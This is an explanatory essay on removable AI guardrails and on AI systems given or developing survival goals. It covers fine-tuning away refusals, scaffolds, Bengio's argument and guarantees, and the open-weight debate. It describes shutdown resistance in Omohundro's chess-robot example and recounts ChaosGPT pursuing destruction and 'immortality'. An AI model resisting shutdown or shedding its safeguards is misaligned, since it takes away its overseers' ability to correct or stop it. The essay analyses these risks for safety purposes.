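# Removable safety guardrails and AI systems built or told to ensure their own survival

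## What a guardrail is, and what it means to build an AI for its own survival

A guardrail is anything people add to an AI system to stop harmful behaviour, such as training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests, a filter that blocks dangerous answers, or a rule about who may use the system. It works only while it stays in place. For example, a developer might train a language model to refuse harmful requests, test it carefully, and publish it for anyone to download. Someone else could then retrain the model until it stops refusing and give it a standing instruction to keep itself running. However careful the developer was, that person would now have a capable system with no guardrails and a goal the developer never chose.

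Other people can change or ignore a safe AI design. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that a recipe for safe AI is not enough without a political and social order that gets people to follow it. The second person's case combines several things that can happen separately, so it helps to know exactly what that person did before weighing Bengio's argument.

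### The parts of the system

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well and gives useful answers. Anyone who has the file of weights can run, copy and change the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, ranks models by how much access companies give to outsiders. At one end are models that nobody outside the company can use. Next are models that customers can use only through the company's own app or programming interface. Some companies also let customers retrain a model without receiving its weights, and the report gives GPT-5 as an example. Further along the scale are open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download.

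This kind of retraining is called fine-tuning. It changes how a finished model behaves by training it further on a comparatively small set of examples. Developers use it to teach refusals, and other people use it to adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking. It can also undo the refusals, even by accident. Ordinary, harmless training data sometimes weakens safety training, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

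A system prompt is a block of standing instructions in plain language that the model receives before any task. Using one requires no model training. A company might use one to set a polite tone, or a hobbyist to set a goal. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, another 2023 essay, Bengio expected that any hacker would soon be able to add such instructions, which he called a "pre-prompt", to a freely available model.

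A language model on its own only produces text. A scaffold is software that reads the model's answer, runs any search or command it contains, feeds the result back to the model and prompts it for the next step. A model working towards a goal in this loop, with little human oversight, is an agent.

The person in the opening case took two steps that require different kinds of access. Removing the refusals required the weights, or at least permission to fine-tune. Ordering the model to keep running required only a system prompt, though the order would have no effect on the world without a scaffold. Someone could give the same order to a model rented from its developer with every guardrail intact. Whether that model would act on the order has to be tested by experiment.

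### Three kinds of guardrail

Who can remove a guardrail depends on where it is. Some guardrails are trained into the model's weights. Others are separate software that filters the model's inputs and outputs or monitors for abuse. Developers also limit access by checking who their customers are, closing the accounts of those who misuse a model, or keeping the weights secret.

| Kind of guardrail | Where it sits | Who can remove it | Does it survive release of the weights? |
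|---|---|---|---|
| Trained into the model (refusals; hazardous material left out of the training data) | In the weights | Anyone who holds the weights, and sometimes a customer with fine-tuning access | Yes, until someone retrains the copy |
| Placed around the model (filters, monitors) | In software on the machines that run the model | Whoever runs the model | No; each new operator decides whether to add any |
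| Limits on access (identity checks, account bans, staged release, secrecy) | In the developer's accounts, contracts and security | The developer, by publishing the weights; a thief, by stealing them | No; publication ends them |

Most developers of closed models use all of these at once, because one layer may catch what another misses. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that sophisticated attackers who get ten attempts still bypass safeguards about half the time. But the developer of a closed model can detect some of these bypasses, fix them for every user at once and block the offender.

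Publishing a model's weights takes those powers away. An earlier framework for frontier models, written by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, relied on three measures for moderate-risk models: identity checks on users, restrictions on what passes through the API, and oversight of where the model runs. Tse and colleagues point out that all three depend on the developer still controlling users' access to the model. They conclude that once the weights are published, safety training is the only mitigation that still applies, and the remaining risk depends largely on whether that training survives further training by others.

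A partial exception, also in the weights, is to leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and nobody can restore the knowledge by removing a guardrail. Tse and colleagues rate this among the most durable defences available, but note that a user can still give the model the missing information at the moment of use. What to leave out is much clearer for limiting a model's knowledge of pathogens than for making it ignore an order to keep itself running, because carrying out that order draws on general skills such as writing code and managing accounts.

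Most people lack the computing power and expertise to fine-tune the largest models themselves. But a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the altered copy, which, as Tse and colleagues observe, ordinary users can then download and run. Hosting sites can take such copies down. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a real barrier to casual misuse but a weak one against motivated people, who can find the file elsewhere or may already have it on disk. Nobody can recall every copy, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

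A developer can at least delay releasing a model's weights. Vetted security partners first tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, wider access followed, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. This delay gives people time to find problems and defenders time to prepare, but it does not protect the copies that people download after the release.

Closed weights can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they doubted that data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. A thief would be in the same position as the downloader in the opening case, but probably with a stronger model.

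The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI leaves loss of control, meaning a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, off its list of risks. This omission bears directly on survival-seeking systems. The stated reason is that no substantial evidence shows open release making this danger worse than closed release does. That comparison, which rests on the evidence so far, leaves open whether the danger is large or small under both. Even without an incident to prove it, the two kinds of release clearly differ in who can intervene. The developer of a rented model can cut off an agent that misbehaves, while for a downloaded copy only whoever runs the hardware can do so.

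### Three origins of survival-seeking

An AI system might act to keep itself running because someone told it to, because training gave it that tendency, or because staying on helps it reach some other goal.

The simplest way to give an AI system a survival goal is to tell it to survive. The operator writes the goal into the system prompt, where anyone with access to the prompt can read it. A developer could also train a model to have the goal by rewarding it for staying in operation until the tendency is encoded in its weights, which leaves no written instruction to read. In both cases a person has given the system an assigned survival goal, and the two methods can be combined.

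Training might also produce a tendency toward self-preservation without anyone asking for it. Bengio worries about systems designed in the image of human beings, which he says would "certainly" have a goal of self-preservation. "Certainly" is too strong for an argument by analogy, since people can copy some human traits and leave out others. In his companion essay, he treats self-preservation as a choice, arguing that evolution had to give animals a strong survival instinct but engineers should avoid designing one into machines. He considers an entity whose main goal is to survive and reproduce the most dangerous case, because it is fully autonomous.

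Instrumental self-preservation is survival-seeking that serves another goal. The standard argument that AI systems would show it goes back to Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which claims that, without special precautions, even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off. A system cannot finish a task once it is off, so one that chooses its actions by how well they serve the task has a reason to stay on, whatever the task is.

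Suppose the robot gets one point for each game it wins and expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running. An operator reaches for the off switch. If the robot does nothing, it can expect 0 further points. If it can block the switch by spending time that would have won it 10 games, it can expect 990. Even if blocking works only one time in a hundred, the expected score is 9.9, which is still more than 0. A system that picks the action with the highest expected score will therefore block the switch, even though nothing in the calculation represents fear or a wish to live. The calculation also includes no reward for letting the operator decide, so a careful designer would have to add one.

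In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro said his argument applied to any sufficiently powerful system that took actions in the world to reach a goal, whether it consisted of neural networks or hand-written rules. He also expected a chess-playing robot to copy itself to other machines and gather resources, since both would let it play more chess. A later version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), answers engineers' usual reassurance that people can always pull the plug. An unplugged robot wins no games, so preventing people from unplugging it becomes a subgoal. Omohundro thought all this obvious. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reported that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the logic and explain it to friends, while members of his lecture audiences had stood up red in the face to dispute it.

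Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay on a Utrecht University site, objects to Omohundro's chess example on the grounds that a chess program searches only through chess moves. Its goal has no meaning outside that space, so more computing power would improve its chess but never lead it to plan how to guard its power cable. This is right about ordinary chess programs, and Omohundro's choice of example invites the objection. But his robot was a system that acts in the world, and the objection weakens as the range of available actions grows. An agent that reads files, browses the web and runs commands may learn that it is going to be shut down and have some means of interfering. Whether such an agent weighs its actions the way the calculation supposes is still an open question, since language models learn from text and feedback, and nobody writes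 a score for them that covers every outcome. The argument gives a reason to look for shutdown resistance, meaning behaviour that prevents or delays a system's being turned off, but it can't be used to predict how often a given model will show it.

Shutdown resistance also looks much the same from outside, whatever its cause. An agent that copies its files to a second server might be following its operator's order, acting on a trained habit, or protecting an unfinished task. Each cause needs a different remedy. Better training might remove a habit or teach an agent to accept interruption, but it helps less against an operator who wants the agent to survive and can retrain it until it complies. That operator doesn't need the agent to reason its way to self-preservation, as Omohundro's robot was supposed to, because the prompt already tells it to survive.

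### Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT

People tried this almost as soon as the tools allowed. On 30 March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released Auto-GPT, a free scaffold for OpenAI's language models that was originally meant to develop business ideas. The user typed in a name, a role and up to five goals. The software then had the model break the goals into smaller tasks, carried those out with web searches and saved files, and returned the results to the model for the next round. Bengio cited it as proof that a question-answering system without goals of its own, such as ChatGPT, needs only a wrapper like Auto-GPT to become an agent.

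Within a week, an anonymous user had given Auto-GPT a different job. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* describes a modified version, running on GPT-3.5, that was told to play a destructive, power-hungry and manipulative character and allowed to continue from step to step without asking permission. Its goals were to destroy humanity, dominate the world, cause chaos, manipulate people and attain immortality. The last was an assigned survival goal in the strict sense. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT 'Wants To Destroy Humanity'* describes the system as seeking its "continued existence, replication, and evolution".

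The attempt achieved nothing, and Bengio treated it as a joke, "for now". The agent searched Google for the most destructive weapon ever built and found the Soviet Tsar Bomba. It concluded that it needed more power to obtain such a weapon, decided to gain that power by manipulating people, and posted on Twitter. It planned to manipulate them within the law, which is odd given its instructions and may be a trace of its safety training. It also tried to recruit other AI tools and failed, as the internet-culture site Know Your Meme records.

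The demonstration was still informative, partly because the user did not have to change the model's weights or strip anything out of it. A few lines of English were enough to set a chatbot to work on a destructive goal and on its own survival. GPT-3.5 ran on OpenAI's servers, and the user reached it through the official programming interface. OpenAI could therefore have ended the experiment by closing the account, which would not have been possible with a downloaded model on the user's own machine. The failure is better evidence of the limits of Auto-GPT and GPT-3.5 than of a flaw in the idea. Auto-GPT was prone to repeating the same subtask endlessly, and GPT-3.5 was the weaker of the models it could use. A reviewer who gave Auto-GPT an ordinary research task that spring got a fuller report with GPT-4.

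## The case that a safe design is not enough

ChaosGPT's user needed little skill and did no damage. Yoshua Bengio's argument concerns what happens when someone with no more skill than that can give similar orders to a far more capable system. Bengio made the argument in his two essays of 2023 and came back to it in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025). Put together, they give four premises:

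1. Knowing how to build a safe AI does not stop other people from building an unsafe one.
2. People can give an AI system a goal in plain language, and that goal may be harmful or may simply be to survive.
3. Even if a system has no goals, someone can put a wrapper around it (a simple scaffold) and so turn it into an agent.
4. Among the many people who could do this, someone will, whether from malice, carelessness or fascination.

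If these are right, a safe design can't be enough, and laws and institutions have to do the rest.

The premises about recipes, goals and wrappers show only that someone could build a dangerous system. In 2023, Bengio argued that once people know how to build superintelligence, they could also build a "potentially rogue AI", an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. He conceded that this did not mean anyone would build one. The claim that someone will depends on the premise about human motives, which is the hardest of the four to quantify.

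### Goals that anyone can supply

In his FAQ, Bengio argues that an AI can understand what people want without doing it, just as corporations understand the law and keep finding loopholes in it. Telling a sufficiently intelligent AI not to harm anyone may therefore not be enough, though many people hope it would be. If someone deliberately gives the AI a harmful goal, better understanding may even make things worse, because the AI will also understand more accurately what that person wants.

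Bengio argues that intelligence and goals are separable, so someone could give a well-made system a bad goal. He grants that people cannot easily replace some of their own goals, such as compassion. But a minority of people ignore theirs, employees and politicians often take on new goals, and AI researchers routinely change a learning machine's goal, for example by training it only to win at Go. The person who sets the goal needn't want to hurt anyone. If someone orders an AI to win a war, that goal may override avoiding harm to people, who are then hurt as a side effect.

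This objection succeeds only if removing a system's safe goals would also ruin its abilities. People can already strip refusals from today's open-weight models by fine-tuning without ruining the models' abilities.

Engineers could still build AI as a tool with no survival instinct, as Bengio urges. But he worries about how anyone could be sure, once the recipe for superhuman AI exists, that "no one will program it with a survival goal". A promise from careful engineers isn't enough, because someone else with the recipe could do it.

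In 2023 Bengio was "quite confident" that people could build superhuman oracles, systems that answer questions and have no agency, no goals and no intention of preserving themselves. He warned, though, that a software wrapper could turn an oracle into an agent, as Auto-GPT had done with ChatGPT. The combined system would then have goals, even though the oracle itself still had none.

At the 2025 talk, one audience member pointed out to Bengio that people could fine-tune or prompt a non-agentic system and use its abilities to build an agent. Another asked whether a superintelligent oracle would turn into an agent by itself. Bengio said that this would not happen naturally and that people would have to decide to make it one. If he is right, that rules out one kind of accident, but people could still turn the system into an agent deliberately.

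### Why someone would do it

One objection in the FAQ is that people who realise a system isn't safe can just not build it. Bengio replies that people may be greedy or malicious, may hold very false beliefs, may fail to notice the danger, or may notice it and take the risk anyway. His example of the last is the Trinity test of 1945, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, which went ahead despite uncertainty about whether a chain reaction might ignite the atmosphere. This example suits his argument better than a terrorist would, because the people who ran the test were neither ignorant nor malicious.

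The essay on rogue AI sorts the motives more fully, into malice, carelessness and fascination. Bengio traces malice to anger, hatred, cults and psychotic episodes. These have always existed, but a single person driven by them has rarely had the means to do catastrophic damage. Building a nuclear weapon takes enormous capital and expertise, but anyone can download software. Carelessness comes mostly from competition. A company fighting for market share, or an army preparing for cyberwar, may find that a system works better with more autonomy and grant it without strong assurances of safety. Some researchers are fascinated by the idea of creating something human-like, with emotions and perhaps consciousness, and may end up giving it human-like drives.

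*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds two groups who might deliberately give an AI a survival goal. Some people would be happy to see superintelligent machines replace humanity, and might release a self-preserving AI for that reason. Others mean well and want a more human-like entity to interact with.

All of this makes it plausible that such people exist, but we can't tell from it how many have the skill and persistence to do more than type a few hostile lines into a chatbot. ChaosGPT shows that some people will try it as a stunt, but that is weak evidence of how often someone would try it in earnest with a system that worked.

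### A predictor without goals

Although Bengio holds that a safe design is not enough, he has been working on an unusually ambitious attempt at one, which he calls Scientist AI.

Developers train language models to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people rate highly. In his talk, Bengio compared this to training an actor and proposed instead training a psychologist, who tries to explain why people say what they do. Suppose the training data contain the sentence "I agree with you", said by an applicant in a job interview. An ordinary model learns to produce similar sentences. A Scientist AI would receive a record that the applicant *said* "I agree with you", which is true whether or not the applicant meant it. It would then have to assign probabilities to possible explanations, such as that the applicant really agrees or that the applicant wants the job.

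A smaller part of the data, such as mathematical proofs and the outputs of programs, carries a different label that marks a statement as a fact about the world. When users put a question in this factual form, the system estimates how likely a statement is to be true, whereas an ordinary model would produce what a person might say.

The other half of the design concerns what training rewards. A forecasting system rewarded for every correct prediction it will ever make could do well by understanding the world, but also by making the world simpler or by misleading people into giving it more computing power. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by scoring the system only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data, so what happens after anyone uses a prediction never affects that training run. The paper calls this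 property consequence invariance and argues that a system trained this way has no stake in what its predictions bring about.

Such a predictor could serve as a guardrail on AI agents that people don't trust. The agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability that the action would cause harm, and ordinary software blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold. Predicting harm doesn't require having goals, so the monitor doesn't have to be an agent. Bengio compares using another agent as the monitor to hiring a prison guard who may be as deceptive as the prisoners.

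### What a bound on harm would guarantee

A guardrail of this kind depends on accurate estimates, so Bengio and his collaborators have looked for mathematical limits on how wrong those estimates can be. Safety tests before release check only a sample of an AI's behaviour, and the AI may recognise that it is being tested. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* instead describes a guardrail that checks every proposed action. It calculates an upper bound on the probability that the action would violate a stated safety rule, given the circumstances at the time.

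Several theories of how the world works may fit the past data equally well but disagree about what happens next. The method searches for a theory that is cautious but still plausible, and uses that theory's estimate of harm. In an invented example, the system gives three theories probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% after seeing the data. Under those theories, the chance that some action causes harm is 0.1%, 0.5% and 8%, respectively. The weighted average is about 0.6%, so a guardrail that blocked anything above 1% would allow the action. If the 5% theory still counts as plausible, the cautious guardrail uses its 8% estimate and blocks the action. If later evidence ruled that theory out, the estimate would fall to 0.5% and the guardrail would allow the action.

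Under the right assumptions, the true probability of harm lies below the cautious estimate, except for a small chance of failure that the designer can set in advance. An unsigned draft, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, identifies the most important assumption as the requirement that the true theory be among those the system considers and start with a probability above zero. Otherwise, the guarantee does not hold. Checking this condition for an AI deployed in the world would require checking that its model of the world is adequate, and the bound was meant to make much of that work unnecessary. Bengio himself lists other open problems, including excessive caution, safety rules written in ambiguous natural language, and an agent that learns to find loopholes in the estimator. The experiments so far used toy settings in which the computer could do the calculations exactly.

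The 2026 paper bounds something different, namely the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor in the first place:

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

Among randomly initialised predictors that reach a given score on the training objective, some fraction may be dangerous. R is the largest such fraction at any score, and C is the most by which training could multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000 (both figures are invented), the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The argument for a tiny R is that a catastrophe would need many coordinated errors, which a system is very unlikely to produce by accident. The argument for a modest C is that no training signal rewards harmful outcomes. Nobody has measured either number in a working system, so for now the bound only shows what would have to be true for the design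 to be safe.

### Leaving the guardrail out

Even if every assumption holds and the bound is as tight as possible, it covers only use of the system as designed. The 2026 paper defines a dangerous predictor as one that would cause too much harm *when deployed behind the guardrail*, so the theorem does not limit the harm the same predictor might cause without the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude deliberate misuse from their result, along with the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor.

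A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Imagine that 99% of deployed systems have a guardrail that holds the chance of serious harm to one in a million, while 1% have none and carry a chance of one in ten. For a system picked at random, the chance of serious harm is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

Almost all of the total comes from the second term, so a perfect guardrail would reduce the first term to zero but barely change the total. The inputs are made up, but the result will be similar whenever unguarded systems are much more dangerous than guarded ones and not extremely rare.

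Removing the guardrail is also easier than building the predictor. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that bad actors could turn their non-agentic AI into an "unguarded agent", perhaps for military or economic purposes, by asking it what to do to reach a goal and then feeding back what they observe after each action. This loop is again a wrapper, here around a system whose makers designed it to have no goals. A more accurate predictor would give better advice to whoever ran the loop.

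The proof also doesn't cover every change to the model. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that developers would have to train a Scientist AI from scratch to get the mathematical guarantee, and would lose it if they instead fine-tuned an existing model to behave like one. Someone who fine-tuned a finished Scientist AI towards their own goal, by rewarding it for results in the world, would also break the proof's conditions. Bengio wants to build agents with similar guarantees too, by training the part that chooses actions together with the part that checks them, but this works only if one developer controls both. If an adversary trains an agent specifically to get past the guardrail, he said, the situation is "hopeless" because no guardrail is perfect.

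### Putting numbers on the argument

How much would a safe recipe help, then, if some people ignore it? The FAQ offers a way to work this out. Bengio asks readers to estimate four probabilities, assuming no relevant change in society or regulation:

- PA is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI, one that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, at a cost a midsize company could afford.
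- PB is the probability, if that happens, that someone will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- PC is the probability, again if A happens, that someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong goal of self-preservation.
- PD is the probability that existing defences will protect us from catastrophe if A and at least one of B and C have happened.

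He then combines them:

risk = PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, which is 1 minus the product of the chance that nobody does B and the chance that nobody does C. The last part is the chance that the defences fail.

Bengio left the values to his readers, and the ones in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves.

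| Invented scenario | PA | PB | PC | PD | Chance of B or C | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| A safe recipe lowers PC | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.028 |
| Better defences also raise PD | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.007 |

At the starting point, the risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 6%. A safe recipe that makes dangerous misalignment five times less likely cuts the risk by a little more than half, to 2.8%. Even if the recipe brought PC to zero, PB would be unchanged and the risk would still be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%. A recipe could hardly bring PC to zero, because it helps people who would have made a mistake, and Bengio's definition of C also includes people who give an AI a survival goal on purpose.

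Improving the defences from 0.8 to 0.95 divides the risk from every source by four, which brings the total down to 0.7% when combined with the safe recipe. On these numbers, better defences alone would reduce the risk more than the safe recipe alone (to 1.5% rather than 2.8%), though different inputs could reverse the order. The natural reply to Bengio would therefore focus on defences, which may themselves rely on safe AI systems.

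The formula assumes that B and C are independent once A has happened, so that learning of a malicious user would not change our estimate of the chance that there is also a careless one. That is doubtful, because cheap access would encourage both. In the starting scenario the error is small. The risk would be 5% if B happened only when C did, and 7% if the two never happened together.

A single value for PD also does not show the effect of repeated attempts, because it has to cover defence against all of them, however many there are. Defences that stop any one attempt 95% of the time would stop all of ten independent attempts only about 60% of the time.

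Bengio suggests calculating the risk from each expert's answers and then averaging the results, which can also change the estimate. Suppose two experts agree that the chance of B or C is 0.6, but one sets PA at 0.9 and PD at 0.5, while the other sets PA at 0.1 and PD at 0.9. Their risk estimates are 27% and 0.6%, which average to 13.8%. Averaging their inputs first and then applying the formula would give only 9%, because the expert who thinks superhuman AI is likely also thinks the defences are weak.

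### Would a thousandfold cut in access cut the risk a thousandfold?

Bengio adds in passing that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability "by almost as much". Whether that is right depends on how common dangerous users are. If *n* people have access, and each independently has a probability *p* of doing something that brings about B or C, the chance that at least one of them does is

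1 − (1 − p)^n

The table compares a million people with a thousand.

| Chance that any one person does it | With 1,000,000 people | With 1,000 people | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 0.001% | about 1,000-fold |
| 1 in a million | 63% | 0.1% | about 630-fold |
| 1 in 10,000 | almost 100% | about 10% | about 10-fold |

Bengio's remark is accurate when dangerous users are very rare, and it nearly holds when they are one in a million. It fails at one in 10,000. A million people would then include about a hundred dangerous users, so cutting the group to a thousand mostly removes dangerous users beyond the first, and there is still roughly a one-in-ten chance that at least one remains. With PA and PD held fixed, the overall risk falls in proportion to the chance that the group includes at least one dangerous user.

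This creates some tension with Bengio's fourth premise, because the more certain it is that someone among the many will do it, the less a given cut in access reduces the risk. Both claims can be roughly true if the expected number of dangerous users is about one, but someone who believes there are hundreds should expect a thousandfold restriction to help much less than Bengio suggests. It would still help a good deal by reducing the risk from near certainty to 10%.

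The calculation also assigns everyone the same risk. Good vetting would remove the riskiest people first, so the total risk would be lower than the table shows, while theft and leaks would make it higher. The thousand who kept access would probably include the competing companies and military organisations that Bengio mentions in his account of carelessness, and vetting hobbyists would not make them more careful.

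### What follows from the gap

Critics who accept that a safe design leaves this gap have drawn different lessons from it. Some think Bengio has picked the wrong kind of AI. They argue that if the weak point is that many people, including scientists, have poor ethics, an AI system shouldn't leave all the ethical decisions to people. They would rather develop ethics into something an AI can learn, then let the AI act within economic and technical arrangements that stop any one agent from amassing power. This might well help against an unscrupulous user of an intact system, since an agent with good values could refuse. But it looks no stronger than Bengio's guardrail against someone who can retrain the model, because that person can train the ethics away too.

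Others treat accidents and malice as separate problems. They think preventing accidents is well worth doing even if hostile states go on to build whatever AI they want, and that the way to deal with those states is to have better AI than theirs.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* ends up much closer to Bengio's view. It argues that keeping scaffolds off a goalless predictor is a commitment people have to keep, and that no theorem about how developers trained the system can show that they will. The draft is unsigned and so carries little authority, but this point doesn't depend on authority, because a proof about software doesn't cover what its owner does next.

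By 2026 Bengio had become more optimistic about the technical problem but remained as concerned about the political one. In 2023 he had written that nobody yet knew how to build AI reliably as a pure tool. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said he could now see a path to avoiding unintended loss of control, and he credited the change mostly to his recent mathematical work. But he said that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could still "remove the guardrail" or tell the system to "fend for yourself", which would be just as dangerous. He concluded that technical safety is not enough and that countries need to agree on how to manage both the risks of AI and the power it confers. He declined to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

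He does think a known method for building safe AI would make governments more willing to regulate. They hesitate partly because they fear falling behind their rivals, and they would have less to fear if companies could show that a competitive system can also be safe. In his view, governments would still need rules for companies that ignored the safe method.

Bengio's largest worry had also shifted from people losing control of AI by accident to a small group using it to seize lasting power, which he now thought was probably more likely. This complicates the case for restricting access, because a thousand people with superhuman AI are easier to watch than a million but also have far more power over everyone else. Bengio proposes that a group of governments share control so that no single one can dominate. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that ten or twenty governments could also combine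 to oppress the rest of the world. Bengio replied that the group should ideally start with democracies and would need a clear contract about its mission, but he admitted that he could not guarantee it would work.

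## Three replies to the argument

Bengio's proposal would leave the most capable AI with a few governments and the organisations they supervise. Many of his critics consider this a bigger danger than the one he wants to prevent. They see wide access to AI as protection because they expect people with safe AI systems to outnumber and outmatch people with rogue ones. Others say that a model told to survive has no will of its own, and that the risk is simply a person misusing a tool. Still others think that focusing on deliberate misuse distracts from a more likely problem, in which AI systems start protecting themselves without anyone asking them to.

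### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, is his friend and frequent debate opponent, as Bengio mentions in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. In January 2024, when LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, he described two strategies to TIME. One is to keep the technology secret and hope that bad actors never get it. The other, which he prefers, is to open it up as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and bad actors always trail behind. He put the second strategy as "my good AI against your bad AI" and said that if someone builds a badly behaved AI, by mistake or on purpose, smarter and better-behaved AIs will take it down, as police and armies do with people.

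LeCun also thinks secrecy is dangerous in itself. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". In a 2026 keynote that Belshaw transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he said that most countries lack the money or talent to build their own language models, so without open models they would depend on systems built elsewhere.

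Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a fuller version of the argument on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that if only one person had an AI with superhuman hacking skills, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair the weaknesses first. He says defenders will also have more computing power than criminals, so they will get more intelligence out of the same models, and will sometimes have better models. He points out that companies such as Hugging Face, which hosts open models, relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities after recent security incidents. He also suggests that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can secure critical systems before the models are released.

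Zuckerberg is less sure about biological weapons. He says there are few precedents to judge by and suggests controlling physical materials because that is easier than controlling knowledge. He would change his approach if harmful examples began to appear.

He applies the same reasoning to the fear that people will lose control of AI altogether. If billions of people have agents that serve their different goals, the agents will check one another, as competitors do in an economy. He thinks the most dangerous course is for a leading company to train a powerful model and keep it for itself, because no other system could then check it.

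Meta has a commercial interest in this argument, which is a reason to check it carefully but doesn't make it wrong. Nolan reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (2026) that the company released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough for a laptop, on the same day, and promised to publish the weights of its more advanced Muse Spark 1.2. Earlier in the year, Meta had declined to release Muse Spark's weights, citing safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*.

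### Bengio's answer on defence

Bengio had answered most of this three years earlier, and he agreed with some of it. In his FAQ, he accepts that good AI systems could help detect new pathogens, protect computer networks and catch fraud. He also accepts that a large and varied set of safe AIs "of comparable intelligence" would help counter a rogue one. The only systems he would restrict access to are superhuman ones that nobody has shown to be safe.

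Bengio's main worry is that the systems may not be equally capable. Someone may find an improvement to the algorithms that produces a sudden jump in intelligence with the data and computing power already in use. The first people to run that system would have "something like dynamite in their hands", with no equally capable AI to oppose it. Bengio would want them to follow strict procedures, with a committee rather than one person deciding what to ask the system in its first tests.

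He also doubts that defence will keep up with attack. Current cyber defences, he writes, are meant to counter single pieces of code that a human has carefully crafted, and an AI could launch many different attacks at once. This is a good reason for concern about computer security, but it doesn't show that attack is easier in every field. When TIME's interviewer raised the same worry, LeCun cited a RAND Corporation study that found the models of the time gave no real help to people seeking recipes for bioweapons. He conceded that future systems were "a different story", so the study can't settle a dispute about superhuman AI.

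A rough calculation shows how Bengio's two worries combine. Let *s* be the share of the world's computing power that rogue systems use, *k* the number of times more intelligence they get from each chip than everyone else does, and *c* the units of defence it takes to stop one unit of attack. The defenders have enough as long as

1 − s > s × k × c

Suppose rogue systems use 0.1% of all computing power. The values of *c* are invented, as is that share.

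| Rogue systems' advantage per chip (k) | Units of defence per unit of attack (c) | Share of computing power the defence needs | Share the defenders have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 10 | 1% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 | 10% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10 | 100% | 99.9% |

The defenders' greater numbers protect them very well against either problem alone, but a lead of almost a thousand to one is too small if both occur together.

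The figure of 100 for *k* comes from Zuckerberg. He accepts that an AI able to improve itself might get 100 times more intelligence, or even more, from each gigawatt of electricity, and might then outweigh everyone else combined. With a hundredfold advantage, it would need just under 1% of the world's computing power to do so, even if defence took only as much computing power as attack. He therefore says that Meta and other companies should devote a significant majority of their computing power to people's own goals, and he hopes that several laboratories will reach self-improvement at about the same time. But a majority is far too little if one system keeps its hundredfold advantage, so his proposal works only if the others catch up quickly. He expects them to, because he says AI companies copy one another's innovations within months. Much therefore depends on what the leading system could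 do in those months.

The calculation also overstates the defenders' strength because it counts all their computing power as defence, including power used for unrelated tasks. Zuckerberg's own agent, for example, plans baking recipes for him and his daughter.

The defence also needs AI systems that reliably do what their owners want. Bengio says in the FAQ that using AI against rogue systems probably requires safe and aligned AI "in the first place". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, gave Zuckerberg a similar answer. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he noted that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. Fortune (2026) reported that he wants governments to pause advanced AI development and favour controllable tools instead.

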